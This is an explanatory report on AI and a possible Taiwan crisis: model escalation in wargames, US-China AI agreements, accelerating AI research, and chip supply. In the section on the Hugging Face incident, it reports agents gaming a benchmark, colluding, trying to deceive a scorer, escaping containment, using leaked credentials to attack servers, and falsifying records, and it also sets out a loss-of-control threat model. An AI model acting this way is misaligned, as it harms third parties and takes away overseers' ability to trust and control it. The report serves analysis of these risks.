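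### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with people in a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 human players, from military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, formed 48 teams to advise the American president. They first recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second part, the president has used the weapon regardless of their advice, a misfire has caused casualties on the Chinese boats, and the teams must decide what to do next.

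GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could have missed a moderate one. Still, the more capable models were clearly no closer to the experts. All three models were more cautious than the experts in one way, as they more often preferred to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also readier to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

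The models' reactions to their instructions are more worrying. The president's stated priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities. Telling the models that every adviser was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, so a leader who relied on them would miss the disagreement that makes a group of advisers useful.

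The human experts were often aggressive too. About 94% of the teams that began aggressively stayed aggressive in the second part, and about 65% of those that began by trying to calm the situation turned aggressive after the misfire. A model that escalates in such a game may therefore be imitating people fairly accurately.

### Twenty answers to the same question

Making a model choose from a list of 21 actions can hide how much its advice varies. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used almost the same Taiwan crisis but let five models write recommendations in their own words. They asked each model the same question 20 times, compared all 190 pairs of answers, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

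A program scored how far the answers in each pair differed in meaning, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, the researchers tried the program on ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form 0.37. They took 0.25 as the threshold for a real difference in meaning. All five models' answers varied far more than rewording could explain. GPT-4's answers varied the most, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini the least.

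Some of this variation is deliberate, because developers normally let a model choose its words partly at random. But when the researchers turned the randomness off and rephrased the question without changing its meaning, the advice still changed. For most of the models, rephrasing could change the advice more than randomness had. Two staff officers who asked about the same crisis in slightly different words could therefore bring their general different plans.

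The score doesn't measure whether the advice is good. A human adviser might also suggest several options in a confusing crisis, but a leader can ask which one the adviser prefers and hold him to his answer. An officer who asks a model once sees only one answer and doesn't know what the other 19 would have been.

### What newer models do

The models in those three studies are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, o1 and Qwen2.5.

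The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In the one exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing.

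All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the simulation replaced its choices with more violent ones.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in scenarios without a deadline and lost every game against the other models, but when there was a deadline it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot be sure the deadline alone caused the change. If it did, testing a model without a deadline would be a poor guide to the advice it would give under one. A war over Taiwan would have many deadlines, such as the hours a landing fleet needs to cross the strait.

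*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers were from the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the American government. They wrote 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

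The number of choices in each game explains part of the gap between 2% and 95%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of the games would include at least one. The rest probably comes from the format. Payne's players could win or lose and had to answer each other's moves, while Jensen's models answered single questions. A real crisis is more like Payne's games in this respect, but its leaders can also stop to talk to each other in private.

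The inconsistency has persisted. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. For DeepSeek, which the PLA often names in its purchasing notices, the second figure was 42%. DeepSeek and GLM, another model the PLA has requested, threatened nuclear force most often. But the model that chose nuclear options least often, Baidu's ERNIE, is also Chinese, so the results do not show that Chinese models are generally more aggressive. All the questions were in English, while PLA officers would presumably ask in Chinese. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

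Neither study had human players for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did, and it includes a simulated crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan. In the opening round, a person playing the United States ordered a naval passage through the Taiwan Strait. Some of the models did the same, and others chose exercises with allies.

### How much the games can tell us about war

Neither human players nor models face real consequences for starting a nuclear war in a game. The lack of real stakes therefore cannot explain why they behave differently in the same game, but it makes both poor guides to what leaders would do. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Alternatively, real leaders may be less restrained than they seem, since there are only about 80 years of nuclear crises to judge from.

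The designers also put some of the conflict into the games. Several of Rivera's nations had clashing goals, and one of Payne's scenarios told a player that the opportunity might not come again. Different instructions can produce different results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and nearly eliminating the randomness cut it by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

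They are right that some of the early alarm came from careless use of models. But they tested only one model, and its scores still rose over the two weeks. The same sensitivity could also increase escalation, since an officer who wants bold options can add a sentence asking for them. In Jensen's study, telling DeepSeek that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised its share of nuclear answers by about eight percentage points. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* states that no known method can prove a model will never recommend a disastrous escalation.

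In most real uses, an officer would also stand between the model and the decision, and he might ignore the model. In September 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a system's warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. An officer might also trust the model too much, as some American personnel trusted Maven before the strike on the school in Minab. A tired officer with ten minutes to decide is more likely to make that mistake, and the experiments with models alone cannot measure how often he would.

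The experiments are good evidence that language models give unstable and sometimes very violent advice in a crisis. They do not show how likely AI would be to turn a war over Taiwan nuclear.

### Decisions faster than leaders can consult

AI could also contribute to a war neither side planned, even if nobody asked a language model what to do. For example, it could speed up military decisions until political leaders cannot keep up.

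A short-range ballistic missile from the Chinese coast can reach Taiwan in less than ten minutes. If Taiwan's software detects a launch, the crews of its own mobile missiles have to move or fire before the Chinese missile lands. They would not have time to consult the president, so the president might authorise them in advance to fire under certain conditions. The PLA has the same reason to prepare an automatic or nearly automatic reply. Each side also has more reason to delegate if it believes the other has done so. After a collision at sea or a missile fired by mistake, both sides' standing orders could lead to several rounds of firing before either government had arranged a phone call.

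Financial markets have had a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but nobody has the authority to halt both militaries in the Taiwan Strait.

The time pressure is greatest with nuclear weapons. China says it would never use them first, but it is developing the ability to launch a counterattack before incoming missiles land. The Department of War said in December 2025 that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. A missile from the American mainland would take about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders might have 25 minutes to check the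 warning, meet and decide.

AI's speed can help leaders in a crisis. If AI did ten minutes of analysis in one, the leaders would gain nine minutes to think or call Washington. They would lose that benefit if their generals used the extra minutes to prepare a larger strike, or if the software produced a confident but false warning that nobody had time to check.

### An exercise that looks like an attack

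Software can also misread the other side's signals. A navy might move an aircraft carrier away from Taiwan to calm a crisis, or to protect the ship before fighting starts. Payne built this problem into his simulation. When an accident made a player's action more violent than intended, only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some players later tried to exploit the impression that they were reckless.

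Military exercises are especially easy to misread because a good exercise looks like preparation for war. In November 1983, during an exercise called Able Archer, NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. A 1990 American government review took seriously the possibility that Soviet leaders had feared a real attack, though some historians doubt that they did.

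In an invented example, China begins a large naval exercise, and Taiwan's analysts think there is one chance in 1,000 that it is cover for an invasion. Their warning software would raise an alarm in 95% of real invasions, but also in 5% of exercises. It now raises one because civilian ferries are loading military vehicles. The chance of invasion is then about 1.9%, though an officer might assume it is 95%. Exercises are so much more common than invasions that 1,000 such cases would produce about 50 false alarms and only one true one.

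As a precaution, Taiwan moves its missile launchers out of their bases. The PLA notices and puts its own missile units on alert, which triggers a second alarm in Taipei. Taiwan then readies its fighters, the Chinese ships switch off their position transmitters, and the software raises a third alarm.

| Stage | Software's estimate of an invasion | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise begins | 0.1% | 0.1% |
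| Ferries load vehicles | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| PLA missile units go on alert | 27% | 1.9% |
| Chinese ships stop transmitting | 87% | 1.9% |

The software is wrong to treat the three alarms as independent evidence. If the PLA would have reacted to Taiwan's moves in the same way whether it was planning an invasion or only an exercise, the second and third alarms are no evidence of China's plans, and the correct estimate stays at 1.9%. Meanwhile, Chinese software could be making the same mistake about Taiwan's launchers and fighters, and each government would see the other's preparations growing.

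Good programmers could allow for such reactions, and an experienced analyst might notice that each alarm had followed one of Taiwan's own moves. Further checks can also expose a mistake, as they did with the false American report about a Chinese ship's cargo. In the example, the president of Taiwan would still make the final decision, but with 87% on the screen and perhaps an hour to act, he would have little reason to wait.

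### What the two governments have promised about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

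In November 2024, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also includes the satellites that detect a launch, the software that interprets their data, the options that planners give a leader, and the communications that carry the order. AI could do all of this work while a person still made the decision. A leader who used nuclear weapons because of a false warning from an AI would therefore not violate the agreement.

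Inspectors could not easily check the promise. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether the software in a bunker requires a human order, and an army could change the program after an inspector left. Both governments still have a strong selfish reason to keep this promise, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without him. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of it, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

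The two governments have promised less about conventional weapons. At the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of the countries present endorsed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

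The United States prefers voluntary principles and published them in a 2023 declaration, which China has not joined. China has said it favours a treaty against some autonomous weapons, but it defines them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Most of the drones and missiles either side might use over Taiwan would fall outside that definition. The PLA newspaper's rule about human commanders applies more widely, but China can change its internal doctrine without telling anyone.

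### The incident channel and the "super intelligence" dialogue

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems, according to the Los Angeles Times. American officials then began discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

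When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two countries announced an agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House account uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the agreement is not specifically about systems that exceed the best humans. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had both agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

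Neither account defines an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

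Progress has been slow since September. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the alert channel as a proposal under development. The two sides had also agreed in September to hold another round of talks by November, but Bessent's reported remarks include no date or results for one.

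| Commitment | What it covers | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | General principles for military AI | No, the principles are too vague |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Hardly, because it depends on secret software and procedures |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits | Yes, they can see whether meetings take place, but not whether practices change |
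| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Undefined AI incidents | Partly, if the two sides publish rules and test calls |

The channel could be useful without any inspections. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, a quick call with technical evidence might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not the start of a war. Beijing would have to take the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

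It is less clear that the channel would help with a misread exercise. In the example from Taipei, the software does what its programmers intended and no AI system breaks out or attacks anything, so both governments might fail to recognise it as an AI incident. They could use the older military hotlines instead, but those connect Beijing with Washington. Beijing cut official contact with Taipei in 2016 and has not restored it, so the two armies most likely to misread each other would have to pass their explanations through the United States.

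## American laboratories and the fear of losing control

Many people who build the most capable American models worry that an AI could act against its developers' intentions and that nobody could correct it or switch it off in time. OpenAI wants to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence would go well beyond that. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI for part of their own research, which could be the quickest route to superintelligence.

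### How AI research could speed itself up

To improve a model, researchers write code, run experiments and keep the ideas that work. If a model can do some of this work, the next model should arrive sooner and be better at it. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help.

Whether the loop accelerates out of control depends on what limits it. Suppose the first model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model lets researchers work 50% faster than the last.

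| Assumption | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Three months of each cycle cannot be shortened | 12 months | 9 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Each model needs twice as much research as the last | 12 months | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 |

In the first row, the times shrink so quickly that the company could build any number of models within three years. In practice, something would slow it down before then, perhaps the wait for a training run to finish or for people to check the work. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. In the third row, good ideas become harder to find, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

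Much of the argument about superintelligence is over which row of the table is closest to the truth. Even if the first row is right, superintelligence might not follow, because a model that excels at programming may improve much more slowly at work where nobody can quickly check the answer, such as diplomacy.

### What the laboratories and their visitors have measured

In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, and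 is little help in estimating how many researchers the agents could replace. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Claude's share of the progress could also be smaller than 26% if the most important tasks were among those it did not lead.

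In a public report that August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the overall figure was above two. One of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

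METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times their old pace without AI's help.

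The estimate depends heavily on which models METR counts. When it included every developer's models, the acceleration was only 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement.

Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it is compatible with a doubling of overall speed. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would take about half the time.

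METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, but outsiders cannot check most of it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify but said the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Google DeepMind has published less about its own pace. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credited self-improvement for the faster release of its Gemini models, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng.

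### Forecasts from one year to several decades

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI that builds its successor by itself "may be only 1–2 years away" (quoted by Lockwood). The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's figures puts full self-improvement less than a year away. By contrast, the median expert in a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

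These forecasts are about different events. The survey asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could build its successor long before it met that standard. This difference probably explains only part of the gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts. People inside the laboratories know more because they see unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations invested in rapid progress. Some well-informed outsiders have recently been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

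### Three ways it could go wrong

The first fear is loss of control, which could begin with an ordinary training problem. Developers reward a model for results they can check, such as a program that passes its tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward by tampering with the tests, and training then strengthens both the tampering and real skill. If the company uses the model to write its software and design the next model, the output outgrows what people can check, and they review a shrinking share of it. By the time they notice the problem, the system may have obtained administrator rights over the computers meant to contain it, or copied itself elsewhere. Any of these steps might fail, but a system much more capable than its supervisors would be better than they are at finding a way out and hiding it.

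The second fear is that the AI obeys perfectly and the wrong person gives the orders. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Anthropic has suggested that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder. A president or chief executive with AI that capable could act without the people who might refuse, and could monitor opponents and break into rivals' networks before a court or legislature could react. Amodei warned in January that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). China's leaders already have a similar incentive on a small scale, since planning software could help them bypass officers they distrust.

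The third is misuse by outsiders, who could pay for access to a model, steal its trained parameters or wait for an open-weight equivalent. If they then got past its safeguards, a few people with little training might carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon that once required a team of experts. The July intrusion into Taiwanese government systems was a mild example.

A remedy for one danger can make another worse. An AI that always obeys its owner reduces the risk of losing control, but it is also more useful to a dictator. Publishing a model's parameters prevents one company from monopolising it, but also lets criminals use it.

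### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented loss of control so far happened in the same month as the Taiwan intrusion. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

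Some of the tasks were mistakenly impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw they involved. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They shared a store of software packages, where they noticed traces of other agents and started leaving messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

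Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags, because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had not set one up, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Records of other ExploitGym runs stored there might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it discovered that a malicious dataset could make the company's servers return unrelated data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of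 the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. This judgement rests largely on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, which may not fully explain what they did. In it, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the results.

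The agents also falsified records of what they had done in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though the falsifications METR noticed were small tests. When the agents explained why, they said they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

Much of the loss-of-control story therefore happened. Agents trained to pass tests looked for a way to cheat, cooperated without permission and tried to hide what they were doing from a checker. They also found a way to break out of the containers meant to isolate them, and obtained administrator access to the shared package store. They do not seem to have wanted this access to save themselves, since an agent that cared most about its own survival would be unlikely to volunteer to crash its own run. The agents were also far from superintelligent, since they never discovered that the check they feared did not exist.

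The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a clue about a test score, not out of hostility, but that is only partly reassuring. A more capable system that behaved the same way could do far more damage for an equally trivial reason. However, OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a public version of ChatGPT would do the same.

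The inquiry had limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and its systems remained compromised after those dates. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents under investigation would have done worse in other circumstances. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

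### Pauses and proposed speed limits

On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its models trained in, and later paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its figures from August show that a narrow pause may achieve little. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of the chips to other models and total use barely changed.

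In September another internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions are evidence that AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of commercial interests.

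On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and governments and industry to manage the pace together. Industry employees also called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's appeal, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

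On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include audits and a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

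The length of the wait matters because new models come quickly. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, roughly six weeks apart. At that rate, a 60-day wait would often last until a newer model had replaced the one on hold, so researchers would always be working with an older assistant. A 14-day wait would hinder them much less.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to require safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control, as 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reported. The limits would be hard to enforce because measuring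 how far a system exceeds people requires problems that people cannot solve but whose answers they can check. Many important questions are not of this kind.

Critics attacked Anthropic's plan for different reasons. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches doubts that the new measures are significant, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. Safety research is also exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

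Outside evaluators could answer part of that objection if they had full access. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories promised them employee-like access but have so far given them less.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known sceptical argument is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A hospital or an army that adopts AI must likewise test it, change its procedures and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power, and would rely on familiar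 controls such as audits and limited permissions. They could fairly say that isolating the agents more strictly would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

Other sceptics suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, since a product that frightens its own makers sounds powerful. Amodei published his second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day. But Anthropic had warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue, and OpenAI gave up a product launch. The companies have reasons both to exaggerate what their models can do and to play down the danger, so we can't tell from their motives which claims are true.

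The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that self-improvement needs only a few companies whose staff take up new tools very quickly, even if hospitals and factories adopt nothing. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used them only modestly at the start of 2026 but was using more than $600 worth of computing a day by mid-August. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had not been released to the public. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay many of AI's benefits and job losses, but would do little to prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

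Sceptics can answer that research also has slow parts. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says a shortage of computing power may matter more over time. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

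## Taiwan's chip factories and the incentive to attack or wait

American laboratories train and run their models on chips that mostly come from Taiwan. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the chips but pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC produces more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and Samsung and Intel make the rest. A war over Taiwan would therefore cut off most of the new computing power American developers are counting on. Some strategists fear that this could give Beijing a reason to attack if it believed the United States was about to build superintelligence.

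### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC has been building in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2021. Its planned investment there now totals $265 billion and includes ten chip factories (fabs), two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length in nanometres, and a lower number means a newer process.

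| Arizona fab | Position in December 2026 | Start of mass production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Makes 4-nanometre chips | Late 2024 |
| Second | TSMC is installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction | Probably 2028 |
| Fourth and fifth | TSMC broke ground in March and December | Later |

The date for the second fab comes from The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The date for the third is an estimate. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the third fab's equipment would start arriving in September 2027, and the second fab needs a little under a year to go from equipment arrival to mass production. TSMC makes nearly all its newest, 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and that should begin to change only with the third fab.

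TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes chips in large volumes. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. But an AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, and TSMC still does all of that in Asia. An AI processor made in Phoenix therefore has to be flown to Taiwan before it can be used to train a model. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor and plans two packaging plants in Arizona, but was still applying for a building permit for the first.

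At the ground-breaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use come from American factories. He expects the share to reach 40% and then 50%, but Mint's account of his speech has no dates. According to the technology site Wccftech, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona once the site is complete. Most of that capacity would still be outside the United States.

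The first fab took more than three years from ground-breaking to mass production, with help from TSMC's engineers in Taiwan. To replace the island's output, the United States would need to build many such fabs at once, and a war might cut it off from those engineers. A reasonable guess is that replacing a useful fraction of the supply would take four years, and replacing the rest would take much longer. Samsung and Intel could accept some orders sooner, but designers would first have to adapt each chip to a different process, which usually takes a year or more.

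### What a blockade would do to each side's AI

During a blockade of Taiwan, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep training and selling models with the chips already in American data centres, which normally last several years. They would lose the supply of new chips, because TSMC exports its chips by air and its fabs need constant electricity. Taiwan generates nearly half its power from imported natural gas and stores only about two weeks' worth.

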